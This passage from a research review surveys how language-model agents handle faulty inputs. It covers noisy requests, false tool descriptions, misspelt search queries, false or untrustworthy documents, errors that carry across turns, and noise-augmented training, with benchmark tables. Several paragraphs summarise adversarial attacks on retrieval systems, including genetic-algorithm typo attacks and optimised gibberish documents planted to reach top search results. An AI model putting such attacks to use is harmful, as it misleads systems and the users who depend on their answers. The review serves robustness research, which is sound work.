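| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
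| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

Clean scores are a poor guide to robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score on APEX-Agents but lost almost half of it when inputs were corrupted, while GPT-5.6-Sol started slightly lower and lost very little. The average loss was larger on Toolathlon than on APEX-Agents as a percentage of the clean score, but smaller in points (6.6 against 15.3).

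The Toolathlon percentages for single models are very uncertain because each clean score comes from only 25 attempts. GLM-5.2 solved four tasks, or 16%, in the clean runs. If it had solved three, its loss would have been 41% instead of 56%, and with five it would have been 64%.

No channel or type of fault was consistently the most harmful. Five models have separate results for all twelve combinations of channel and type on both benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, faults in the procedures did the most damage, and redundant information hurt more than missing or incorrect information. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other fault. The agent could have recovered by asking the simulated user, who would have supplied the missing detail. This result goes against a general rule that faults on the user's side are mild.

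Xu and colleagues say that sensitivity depends more on which channel contains the fault than on the type of fault, but the difference is slight. They measured how similarly two faults affected the same model on the same tasks, after allowing for clean performance. The average correlation was 0.45 for faults in the same channel, 0.37 for faults of the same type and 0.39 for faults that shared neither. All three values are moderate, so different faults tend to break some of the same tasks. Adding the separate losses to predict the effect of combined faults therefore counts a task twice if each fault alone would break it.

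### General capability and robustness

The three most capable models in the table lost less than half as much as the other seven on average, but the link between capability and robustness was weak on both benchmarks and not statistically significant. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a moderate link is still possible. Models of nearly equal capability can differ greatly in robustness. The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on the index, yet one lost 4.4% on APEX-Agents and the other 46.6%. Their losses on Toolathlon were almost equal, so a model's robustness on one kind of work does not reliably predict its robustness on another.

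Zhou and colleagues likewise found that larger models did not reliably cope better with misleading tool descriptions or tool errors. Wang and colleagues say that thinking models were mostly less robust than others because they build elaborate arguments around the noise instead of ignoring it, but their scores give this little support. Of the eight models tested both with and without thinking, six lost a smaller share of their score with thinking when tool noise was added to τ²-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lost 22% with thinking and 32% without. On the search questions, some models lost more with thinking. As in HIVE, whether thinking helps seems to depend on the task and the fault.

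### Faults that agents do not notice

The 30 failures that Xu and colleagues examined, mentioned in the opening section, all came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it stated the problem clearly but gave up without asking the user or checking the source again. It did not suspect in any of the 30 that an instruction, the earlier conversation or a tool's output was unreliable.

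A run on an APEX-Agents task shows how this can happen. The agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would create for the buyer. The market valued the buyer at 17.1 times its annual earnings, and the buyer was paying 4.5 times earnings for a company that earned $466 million. The correct answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million. The fault deleted 17.1 from a plan in the earlier conversation, although the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could read. The agent multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price. It should have inferred that something was missing when it read an instruction to hold the buyer's multiples constant, but it dismissed the instruction as irrelevant.

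False tool descriptions are hard to notice for a similar reason. When Xu and colleagues edited the tools available to Hunyuan-3-High, replacing a tool's description with a false one lowered success by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 and adding a nonexistent one by 4.3. In one case, a file-reading tool was falsely described as able to open only certain file types. An agent that believes this never tries the other files, so it sees no error and never learns that they would have opened. If the tool is missing, the agent can see that it needs another method.

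This explanation makes sense, but the evidence is thin. Only 19 tasks had a false description and 19 had a tool removed, so the difference is between a net loss of four tasks and a net loss of one. Visible errors can also do great harm. In the retail tasks of Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1's success fell from 74.1% to 52.9% when tools returned wrong facts, but to 26.8% when they failed visibly. An agent needs to notice the fault and have another way to get the information.

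Success rates don't measure how much faults increase token use. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average when the task contained a fault. The median barely changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase. Successful runs with incorrect tool descriptions used the most tokens, apparently because the agent kept guessing how to call the tool.

### When the tool returns too little

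*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested single tool calls. Seven models had to choose one of 16 simulated tools, fill in its arguments and interpret the result. Average success was 97.9% in clean cases and fell to 91.8% with altered tool names and descriptions, 77.3% with unclear or distracting requests, 68.8% with runtime errors and 45.5% with corrupted results. When the result lacked some of the evidence, average success was 14.2%.

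Some of those last failures were unavoidable. A human reviewer examined 60 damaged results and judged that the correct answer was at least partly recoverable from all of the lightly damaged ones, 70% of the moderately damaged ones and 35% of the heavily damaged ones. Partial recovery may not be enough, because the scoring requires the expected result. At least one of the seven models succeeded in 34% of all 144 damaged cases, but in only one case from the heavily damaged third. The 14.2% figure therefore reflects both a real weakness and some impossible tasks. The lightly damaged cases are better evidence of the weakness, because no model succeeded in more than half of them, although the reviewer found the answer at least partly recoverable in every one they checked. A deployed agent might do better because it can call the tool again.

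Zheng and colleagues also applied five pairs of faults together, such as a contradictory request and a tool result with several competing answers. These are joint faults within a single tool call. They compared the success rate under both faults with the rate under the worse fault alone, found that it was usually lower, and describe this as a negative interaction. But two faults that do not interact at all would usually do more harm together than the worse one does alone. The averages they report are enough to calculate what the three rules from the opening section predict:

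| Strength of faults | Worse fault alone | Both faults, observed | Add the losses | Multiply the ratios | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 62.1% | 44.8% | 53% | 56% | 22% |
| Heavy | 29.2% | 20.0% | 4% | 22% | 2% |

At medium strength, the pairs did more harm than the additive and multiplicative rules predict. At heavy strength, they did much less harm than the additive rule predicts and about as much as the multiplicative rule predicts. The log-odds rule overpredicts the harm at both strengths. These results are averages over five selected pairs and seven models, with only 16 tasks for each combination of model, pair and strength, so individual pairs may behave differently. Zheng and colleagues also left out pairs that nearly always caused failure.

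### Training with faults

Clearer information can remove some of these failures without any training. When Zheng and colleagues put a readable name next to each obscure tool name, GPT-5.4-mini completed all 30 tasks, up from 21. Several groups have tried exposing agents during training to faults that nobody can fix in advance.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task many times and training makes the behaviour of the better attempts more likely. All attempts were clean at first. Once the model did almost as well with a given type of noise as without it, with a gap below 5 percentage points, they made that noise harder and more frequent, up to a limit of half the attempts. They also scored noisy attempts only against other noisy attempts, so that the model did not learn merely that clean tasks are easier.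 These are the average success rates over six kinds of service task:

| | Qwen3-8B, clean | Qwen3-8B, noisy | Qwen3-32B, clean | Qwen3-32B, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 19.3% | 14.9% | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| Trained without noise | 28.6% | 22.1% | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Trained with noise | 29.9% | 25.9% | 37.7% | 32.1% |

Training with noise raised scores on noisy tasks by about 4 to 5 points more than ordinary training did, and it did not lower scores on clean tasks. It reduced the gap between clean and noisy performance by more than a third. But most of the total improvement came from ordinary training, and the larger model still failed two thirds of the noisy tasks.

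The noisy test was AgentNoiseBench, which shares several authors with this study. The training used many of the same types of fault, so the results don't show that an agent learns to handle unfamiliar ones. Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that it can. They trained a small model on typos, confusing duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but not on tool errors. The training still closed about 27% of the gap that tool errors caused, perhaps because the model became more likely to try again.

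Too much noise during training can cancel most of the benefit. When Chen and colleagues added noise to every attempt, the smaller model's success on noisy delivery tasks rose only from 11.75% to 13.25%, compared with 16% after training without noise and 21.5% under their gradual method. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a similar limit for a small model whose tools failed at random during training. Failure rates up to 5% did little harm, but at high rates the model completed too few tasks to learn from its successes. Increasing noise gradually also worked in the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), where training with noise substantially improved performance under faulty conditions and left standard scores the same or slightly higher.

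## When a wrong word fetches the wrong document: retrieval errors

In AgentNoiseBench and AgentPerturb, the tester chose which input to corrupt. When an agent relies on retrieval, a fault in the customer's words can also change which documents the agent reads, so a typo may lead it to the wrong policy. Most experiments cover only part of this chain, either from the typo to the search results or from a bad document to the answer.

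### From a typo to a refused return

Suppose Mei Davis asks a shop's agent, "Can I return my water botle?" The shop's library has a page saying that customers may return bottles and cups, and a page on water filters, which they may not return once opened. The agent searches for "return water botle". No page contains "botle", so the keyword search ranks the pages by "return" and "water", and the page on filters comes first. The agent reads that opened water products are not returnable and refuses the request. It gets no error message, and the page is genuine and up to date.

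These are chained faults, but the agent can break the chain. It may correct the spelling when it writes the search query, find the right page further down the results, or notice that the page it fetched is about filters. In the experiments on misspelt queries below, the text goes straight to the search engine, so the results probably overstate the danger for agents that write their own queries.

### Keyword search and embedding search

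Keyword search gives a document points for each query word it contains, with more points for rare words. The usual formula, BM25, requires exact matches, so a misspelt word adds no points. The damage depends on how well the other words identify the document. In Davis's query, the misspelt word was the only one that distinguished bottles from filters.

Embedding search uses a model that turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It ranks documents by how closely their lists match the query's, so a search for "flask" can find the page on bottles. A misspelling breaks up the word's tokens, as in HIVE, which changes the query's whole list. The change may be small if the model's training data included many typos, but a large change can make the query match the wrong page more closely.

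*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on both kinds of search. The table shows the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top five results for BM25 and for one embedding model, BGE.

| Questions | Search | No typos | Typos in 10% of words | Typos in 25% of words | Relative loss at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
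| HotpotQA (facts from several Wikipedia pages) | Embedding | 71.8% | 62.9% | 47.8% | 34% |
| | Keyword | 60.8% | 54.3% | 41.9% | 31% |
| Natural Questions (typed into Google) | Embedding | 64.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% | 47% |
| | Keyword | 35.9% | 25.9% | 17.1% | 52% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | Embedding | 36.1% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 23% |
| | Keyword | 45.2% | 35.9% | 29.9% | 34% |

Perçin and colleagues conclude that keyword search withstands typos better than embedding search, but their results only partly support this. Typos lowered the keyword score by a slightly smaller percentage than the embedding score on HotpotQA, but by a larger percentage on the other two datasets. The difference was clearer when the HotpotQA questions were padded with needless detail, which lowered the keyword score by 26% and the embedding score by 7%.

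Search also seems more fragile than the language model that reads the results. With typos in 10% of the words, the two search methods lost between 11% and 28% of their clean scores, whereas the HIVE models lost almost nothing. The tests used different questions and measures, so this is only a rough comparison.

Embedding models differ greatly in how much a wrong word harms their search results. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, misspelt one keyword in search queries that averaged six words. The quality of the top ten results fell by about 42% with an older model, Contriever, but by only 6% to 12% with three newer general-purpose models. It fell by about 27% with two models specialised for reasoning. Replacing one word with a synonym did more harm than a misspelling to the newer general-purpose models' results, lowering their quality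 by at least 22%. The test did not include keyword search.

### From the search results to the answer

Perçin and colleagues also measured how typos affected the answers. They gave three small models the clean and misspelt questions with no documents, with only the correct documents, and with the documents the search returned. Typos made the answers much worse when the models had no documents. With the correct documents, the models mostly recovered, especially at the 10% level. With the search results, the quality of the answers largely depended on the quality of the search, most clearly on Natural Questions.

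As in the repair test from the opening section, supplying the right page removed most of the loss, so the typos must have done most of their harm by disrupting the search. The link between search and answer quality is weaker for individual questions. For Llama-3.1-8B with BGE on Natural Questions, the change in a question's search score correlated with the change in its answer score at 0.35 for the lighter typos and 0.40 for the heavier ones.

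*QE-RAG* (2025) found that correcting queries before the search helped on six sets of questions, as did training the search model on misspelt queries. However, Perçin and colleagues point out that spell checkers often flag specialist terms as errors. Spell checkers could also flag a shop's product names.

### False, irrelevant and untrustworthy documents

The harm from a bad document depends on what is wrong with it. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, replaced the search tool of 12 question-answering systems with a language model that wrote one new document for each search. They degraded three properties:

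- **Trustworthiness:** the document appeared to come from a known fake or misleading website, but its facts were correct.
- **Relevance:** the document was accurate but answered an unrelated question.
- **Factuality:** the document addressed the query but contained severe factual errors.

Each system attempted 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, which requires longer searches, and could search up to 100 times per question. Six of the systems were versions of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and the rest used small open models. These are the averages over all 12:

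| Property degraded | Correct, half the documents bad | Correct, all documents bad | Confidently wrong, all documents bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 64.7% | 56.8% | 18.7% |
| Relevance | 58.3% | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| Factuality | 47.5% | 17.1% | 49.4% |

With good documents, the systems answered 65.8% of the questions correctly and 19.3% confidently but wrongly. Accuracy fell by 18 points when half the documents were false and by fewer than 8 when half were irrelevant. This is probably because an agent can recognize an off-topic document and search again, whereas a false document appears to answer the question. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) also found that documents with factual errors affected performance more than irrelevant ones.

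When every document was false, the systems still answered about 34% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but only 0.3% of BrowseComp-Plus questions. Rousseau and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' memory, and a test without any documents supports this explanation. A question about a shop's return policy is more like those in BrowseComp-Plus, because the model is unlikely to have learned the answer in training.

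Signs of an unreliable source had no effect on some systems. Search-R1, a small open search agent, had a success rate between 78% and 80% however dubious the websites looked. GPT-5-mini's success rate at its highest reasoning effort fell from 63% to 33% as the websites looked more dubious, mainly because the share of runs in which it used up its 100 searches rose from 32% to 63%. This caution lowered its success rate because the dubious-looking documents happened to be correct.

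Rousseau and colleagues therefore also use a score that rewards caution. A correct answer earns 1, and a wrong or malformed one earns 0. Declining to answer, or running out of searches, earns 1 − ρ, where

ρ = share trustworthy × share relevant × share factual.

If every document is false, ρ is 0 and declining earns full credit. When all documents were bad, GPT-5-nano at medium effort answered an average of 41% of questions correctly across the three tests, down from 83%, but its score on this measure stayed at about 0.84. Search-R1's score fell from 0.80 to 0.37 because it kept giving wrong answers.

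The formula could handle documents with several faults, but Rousseau and colleagues varied one property at a time and kept the other two intact, so their results cover only single faults. The results also do not quite match Davis's case, because the page on water filters is accurate and looks relevant.

### Query errors crossed with document errors

*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) combined faults in the question with faults in the documents. It used 6,000 questions about finance, economics and public policy, each in its original form and with four kinds of change: character errors, word errors, altered grammar and added irrelevant information. It paired these versions with the correct passage, a reworded passage, a passage with the answer removed, and the passages that real search models returned.

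This grid contains joint faults, but Zeng and colleagues publish only averages. In the table, the query score averages results for altered questions with the correct passage, the document score for altered passages with the original question, and the search score for retrieved passages with the original question. The overall score averages the whole grid.

| Model | Query | Document | Search | Overall |
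|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 | 0.427 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.583 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.584 | 0.490 | 0.583 | 0.555 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.631 | 0.469 | 0.592 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.563 | 0.363 | 0.567 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 | 0.422 |
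| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 | 0.542 |

Without separate scores for the clean condition and for each pair of faults, we cannot tell whether the faults interact under any of the three rules. The query, document and search scores also don't measure whether a typo makes the search return the wrong page, because the query test always supplies the correct passage and the search test always uses the original question.

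Every model scored lower on altered documents than on altered questions, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that documents are the weak point. The scoring may exaggerate this weakness. The models had instructions to answer strictly from the passage and to reply "no such info" if it was unrelated to the question. But if a model could answer a question without any documents, it got credit only for the correct answer, even when the passage lacked it. A model could therefore lose marks for following its instructions.

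The opening section's four-condition test of a typo and an outdated policy could measure both the chain and the interaction if the search used the misspelt query. The typo might make the search miss the outdated page and find the current one, which would be a compensated success.

### Searching for harmful typos in documents

Documents contain typos too. *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (2024) introduced an automatic search for typos that harm retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system answers from retrieved documents. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), the method uses a genetic algorithm to attack RAG systems with typos and other small changes to their documents. A genetic algorithm produces many altered versions, keeps those closest to its goal, and combines and alters them again over many rounds.

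The resulting typos may look accidental, but they are adversarial text, so they do not show how often ordinary typos do harm.

Later work studied both deliberate attacks and accidental errors. *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (2025) uses a small language model to alter passages. It evaluates each version by how likely the model is to answer wrongly and how closely the passage resembles the query, because a passage can mislead only if the search finds it. *SAGE* (2025) tests the search alone by adding 18 corrupted copies of each document to the collection.

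A corrupted document can start another chain of errors because the search may fail to find it. *RAGStress* (2026), a test of corrupted documents, therefore records how often the search returns nothing.

Li and colleagues tested a stronger attack with full access to the search model. They added 50 short documents of optimised gibberish to collections of millions. With Contriever, at least one of these documents reached the top 20 results for 99.5% of HotpotQA questions, but with GTE, one of the newer models, none did. Documents optimised against one model mostly failed against others.

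### Whether irrelevant documents can help

*The Power of Noise*, by Cuconasu and colleagues, reported that adding random documents to the prompt could raise accuracy by up to about 35%. *The Powerless Noise*, by Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), reproduced the benefit, but only when the passage containing the answer stood next to the question. In that position, Llama 2 answered 56.5% of questions correctly with the passage alone, 48.8% with one random document added, and 58.7% with 14. When the passage was in the middle or farthest from the question, adding 14 random documents lowered accuracy to about 35%.

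The original instructions asked for at most five tokens, and the software cut off every answer after 15. Mazuryk and colleagues changed these settings one after another, keeping each earlier change. For Llama 3, the apparent effect of the random documents reversed three times:

| Settings | Correct passage only | With 14 random documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.6% | 67.9% |
| Chat format added | 67.5% | 35.2% |
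| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Instructions rewritten | 87.0% | 85.1% |

Under the original settings, 73.6% of Llama 3's outputs without random documents contained a placeholder, such as a blank line, instead of an answer. Once the model used its chat format, the most common problem was that answers stopped early. The large gain and the large loss therefore reflect the test settings more than how the model uses documents.

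With the final settings, adding 14 random documents lowered the accuracy of all five models by between 0.2 and 2.6 points. When the instructions were worded differently, Qwen2.5 gained 2.2 points, but most of the other models lost accuracy. Random documents thus do little harm to these models when the correct passage is also present, but they do not reliably improve accuracy.

Unlike a random document, Davis's page on water filters resembles the question but lacks the answer. When Mazuryk and colleagues added one such document, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 42.8%, a bigger drop than one random document caused. They ran this comparison only with the original settings, which may have exaggerated the loss. But their test always included the correct passage, whereas Davis's agent might read only the page on filters.

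## Faults carried from one turn to the next: Drift-Bench and multi-turn science tasks

A system that answers only one question can use a wrong document only once. In a conversation, the agent's mistaken conclusion stays in the text it reads on every later turn, where a turn is one customer message and the agent's response. The customer may correct the mistake, especially if the agent asks. If nobody does, the agent may still be relying on it when a second fault occurs.

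Most of the experiments below introduce a single fault and trace any further faults it causes. The exception is a test that repeats one kind of fault within a conversation.

### When asking helps

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, measured how much agents gain from being able to ask questions about a faulty request. They used 200 tasks involving databases or a Linux operating system and 150 involving online services. At least two of three older models could solve each task. Language models then wrote faulty versions of each request, each with one kind of fault. Seven models attempted the tasks under three conditions: with the original request, with a faulty request and no way to ask about it, and with a faulty request and permission to question a user simulator that knew the real goal.

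On the original requests, the models succeeded in 84.2% of the database and system tasks and 69.7% of the service tasks. The table gives the averages for the faulty requests.

| Fault | Example | Database and system: no questions | With questions | Services: no questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Talks about technology shares before asking about medals | 47.6% | 56.5% | 56.4% | 38.2% |
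| Premise | Refers to a film festival that never took place | 49.9% | 59.3% | 45.2% | 29.3% |
| Parameter | Leaves out the date of a football match | 41.2% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 33.0% |
| Expression | Says "moon cycle" for "month" | 45.8% | 61.2% | 64.0% | 38.9% |

In the database and system tasks, letting agents ask the user questions raised the success rate for every model and every kind of fault. It helped most when a detail was missing, probably because a user can supply a detail such as a date in one reply. But even with questions, the success rate stayed at least 23 points below the rate for the original requests. Some agents asked good questions and then failed at the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, asked the user three relevant questions about a vague request, got the answers, and then made elementary mistakes in its script.

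The drop in performance when agents could not ask questions is hard to interpret. The model that wrote the faults had instructions to make each task solvable only after clarification. Many faults turned out milder than intended, since agents solved 41% to 64% of the tasks anyway. For instance, the remark about technology shares leaves the question about medals fully answerable. The failures therefore include both weak performance and tasks that no agent could have solved without asking.

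### When the option to ask does harm

In the service tasks, average success fell by 16 to 25 points when agents could ask questions. The success rate rose in 7 of the 28 combinations of model and fault, although Bao and colleagues describe the drop as universal. Three models account for nearly all of the loss. Averaged over the four faults, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 51% to 3%, Llama 4 from 59% to 5%, and Qwen3 from 61% to 26%. The average for the other four models fell only from 53.4% to 52.5%.

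Falls this steep suggest that the models' tool use broke down. In one case that Bao and colleagues describe, a model wrote valid tool calls when it couldn't ask questions, but when it could, it repeatedly mismatched brackets and left out quotation marks. In another, when the model couldn't ask questions, it moved on after a service returned an error and completed the task. When it could ask, it gave up as soon as the error appeared. It hadn't asked any questions by then, so the questions themselves can't have caused the failure.

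Bao and colleagues did not run a fourth condition that would have settled the question, in which the agent gets the original request with permission to ask. If success had fallen there too, the new instructions would be to blame, regardless of the input fault.

Agents also need to ask questions before they act, because asking later cannot undo an action. When a database or system request contained a false premise or lacked a detail, agents avoided high-risk actions before clarifying in only about 29% of cases. Questions also help only if the user answers them, and success was lowest with a simulated user who was reluctant to give details.

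### Errors that appear late and stay

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, followed faults through longer tasks. They divided 620 problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics into tasks of 3 to 13 turns, in which later turns depend on earlier results. They introduced 13 kinds of fault, such as unfamiliar units, false premises and misleading methods. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, worked through the clean and faulty versions separately so that the two traces could be compared. A language model and human annotators judged, from the faulty turn onwards, whether the agent's information was correct, whether it had completed the step, and whether its reasoning was valid.

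In one example, the agent must calculate the age of a piece of fossil wood by comparing its radioactivity with that of living wood, 15.3 decays per minute. The fault deletes that figure. In turn two, the agent assumes a value of 15.0 without disclosing the assumption. Its later arithmetic is correct, but in turn six it reports an age of 15,200 years instead of 15,400.

An agent can complete every step of a task while working from bad information. When Lyu and colleagues corrupted data or statistics, average accuracy fell from 93.9% to 49.5%, but the share of turns in which the agent completed its step fell only from 99.5% to 97.3%. A monitor that checked only the agent's progress would have missed most of these failures.

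The delay before the first visible failure depended on the kind of fault. Lyu and colleagues date the failure to the first turn in which the faulty run does worse than its clean partner on any of the three judgements. Of the failures caused by an unfamiliar term, 94% appeared at once. But 74% of those caused by a misattributed citation, and 58% of those caused by corrupted data, appeared only after at least two more turns. In these delayed cases, the agent had accepted the faulty information earlier, but the information did no visible damage until a later step used it.

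Of the errors that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, 82.9% were still present in the final turn and 17.1% had disappeared. These figures exclude errors confined to a single turn, so they understate how often agents recovered. An error that first appears in the second-to-last turn also has only one turn to disappear.

A more serious limit is that Lyu and colleagues wrote the user's turns in advance, so an agent that asked for the activity of living wood would have just received the next part of the task. Some of the corruption was also undetectable. In one example, the fault changes the label of a single genetic variant in a table, and nothing else in the conversation contradicts it. The 82.9% therefore measures how often agents fail to correct themselves without help, in tasks where correction was sometimes impossible. We can't infer from it how often errors would persist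 with a customer who can object.

### Where the fault falls

An early fault has more turns in which to spread, but the agent also has more turns in which to notice it. Lyu and colleagues compared early, middle and late positions for seven kinds of fault. These are the average losses in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Fault | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar term | 3.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
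| Changed unit | 3.7 | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| Changed symbol | 5.6 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Missing condition | 22.4 | 18.2 | 24.5 |
| Contradictory step | 44.4 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| Correlation treated as cause | 41.3 | 85.9 | 77.4 |
| Misleading method | 30.6 | 36.7 | 37.3 |

Late faults did the most harm in five rows and middle faults in two, whereas AgentNoiseBench found the middle worst for most models. The last row is close to a tie, and without Gemini 3.7 Flash the middle position is worst there too. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a late fault leaves less opportunity for checking. That is plausible, but as in AgentNoiseBench, the later faults may have corrupted more important information.

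### The same fault two or three times

Lyu and colleagues also repeated some faults at different turns of one conversation, which makes them joint faults, though always of a single kind. They report only the losses for this test, not the clean scores, so the multiplicative predictions below are ranges that cover clean scores from 85% to 100%.

| Fault | Loss from one | Loss from two | Two, if losses add | Two, if survival ratios multiply |
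|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 26.9 | 48.2 | 54 | 45–47 |
| Misleading method | 44.8 | 74.4 | 90 | 66–70 |
| Contradictory step | 59.2 | 74.1 | 118 | 77–83 |

All three pairs did less harm than the additive rule predicts, and for contradictory steps that rule predicts an impossible loss. The log-odds rule also predicts too much harm in every row. The multiplicative rule comes closest and fits false premises well. The loss from three false premises, 60.9 points, lies within its predicted range of 58 to 61, so false premises seem to do harm more or less independently. Pairs of misleading methods did somewhat more harm than the multiplicative rule predicts, but adding a third did no further harm. These are averages over eight models, and the individual models vary considerably.

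### An assumption and an old record

Two different faults could interact more strongly. Suppose Mei Davis bought the same $54.04 water bottle in two separate orders. She sent the first back last week and now wants to return the second. In turn two she asks to return "the water bottle", and the agent assumes without asking that she means the first order.

Nothing goes wrong for the next three turns, while Davis confirms her identity, asks how long refunds take and chooses her credit card. In turn six the agent looks up the first order. A current record shows that its return is already under way, so the agent realises its mistake and switches to the second order. But suppose the lookup returns a copy saved two weeks ago, when both orders were marked "delivered". The agent reads out the item and the price, Davis says yes, and the agent files another return for a bottle that she has already sent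 back. (This assumes that the return tool doesn't check the order's status itself.)

| | Current record | Two-week-old record |
|---|---|---|
| Davis names the second order | Correct return | Correct return |
| Davis says "the water bottle" | Correct return, after a detour | Wrong return |

The old record does no harm if Davis names the order, because the entry for the second order has not changed. The failure is emergent because it arises from the two faults together. Her vague request led the agent to the wrong assumption, which started its own chain of errors, but it did not make the record old. Someone reading the trace would see the first wrong action in turn six and might blame only the record. However, asking Davis in turn two which order she meant would have prevented the failure, even with the old record.

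### Stepping in during the conversation

If the agent doesn't ask, another program could detect the problem and prompt it. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method called ReIn, short for Reasoning Inception. A second language model compares the conversation with a list of known errors. If it finds a match, it writes a short diagnosis and a recovery plan, which the software inserts into the agent's record as though the agent had thought of them. The agent's training and standing instructions stay the same.

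Kim and colleagues adapted 98 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench. Each conversation opened with three prewritten messages. For ambiguous requests, these were the request, a reply that misread it, and a complaint such as "That's not what I wanted at all," so the agent started in the middle of a chained fault. The other tasks contained requests the agent had no means of fulfilling, such as choosing a seat. The recovery plan was to file an internal report and then finish the task if the request was ambiguous, or to hand the request to a human if it was unsupported.

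Without ReIn, the agents, which ran on older Claude models, succeeded in almost none of the ambiguous cases and about 20% of the unsupported ones. ReIn raised average success with every model that Kim and colleagues used to write the plans, and it did better than adding the same recovery rules to the agent's standing instructions. Most attempts still failed. In three runs on one kind of ambiguous airline request, the agent succeeded in 5, 7 and 7 of 27 tasks.

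Part of the gain comes from the scoring. An ambiguous case counted as a success only if the agent filed the report, and the original standing instructions never mentioned reports. Agents without ReIn may therefore have resolved some misunderstandings even though they scored near zero.

Some of the recorded failures look like reasonable service. One customer, who was ill, wanted to change a ticket that the airline does not allow passengers to change. The inserted plan was to transfer her to a human. The agent offered a transfer or a cancellation under her travel insurance, and she chose to cancel. Kim and colleagues scored this as a failure but acknowledge that it might be acceptable in practice. In another case, the second model, which was small, missed a request for a wishlist. The agent correctly told the customer that it could not create one, but this counted as a failure because it did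 not transfer her.

Detection was easy in the main test because every conversation contained an error at the turn where ReIn ran. The larger model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, flagged 96% to 100% of these errors, but that figure does not measure false alarms. When Kim and colleagues let ReIn run on every turn of the airline tasks, success improved in most scenarios. In one of those conversations, a customer insisted that three people had travelled on a booking that listed only one. ReIn first had the agent file a report and then, when the customer repeated the claim, transfer the case to a human, which also counted as a failure in the scoring.

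The inserted plan also had to give the agent a tool to use. When it contained only instructions to begin the reply with "Sorry for the inconvenience" and complete the task as usual, the success rate was 0%.

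## Applying several faults at once: ReliabilityBench and joint tests of other AI systems

Davis's wrong return happened only because the request was vague and the record was old, so a test of either fault alone would have missed it. To find such failures, a tester has to run the same tasks with the faults separately and together. ReliabilityBench does this with agents that use tools, but its published results are too coarse to show whether the faults interact. The most detailed measurements come from two related fields, robot control and answering questions about images.

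### The reliability surface

Gupta built ReliabilityBench from 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each task is a single written instruction, such as booking the cheapest flight between two cities for a named passenger. There is no simulated customer to answer the agent's questions, and a program checks the final state of the calendar, booking or order.

The benchmark varies three quantities. The first, ε, is the amount of rewording. At 0.1 the instruction gets synonyms, different date formats and a new order of conditions, and at 0.2 it also gets paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections. The rate of tool faults is λ. At 0.2, between 15% and 20% of tool calls go wrong, for example because the tool refuses after too many requests. The number of attempts that must all succeed is k, as in pass^k. Gupta combines them in a reliability surface:

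R(k, ε, λ) = pass^k averaged over tasks, with rewording ε and tool faults λ.

For a fixed k, we can plot the agent's reliability as a surface over two axes, rewording and tool faults. One edge shows rewording alone, another shows tool faults alone, and the interior shows both together. If the losses add, a given amount of rewording lowers reliability by the same number of points at every level of tool faults.

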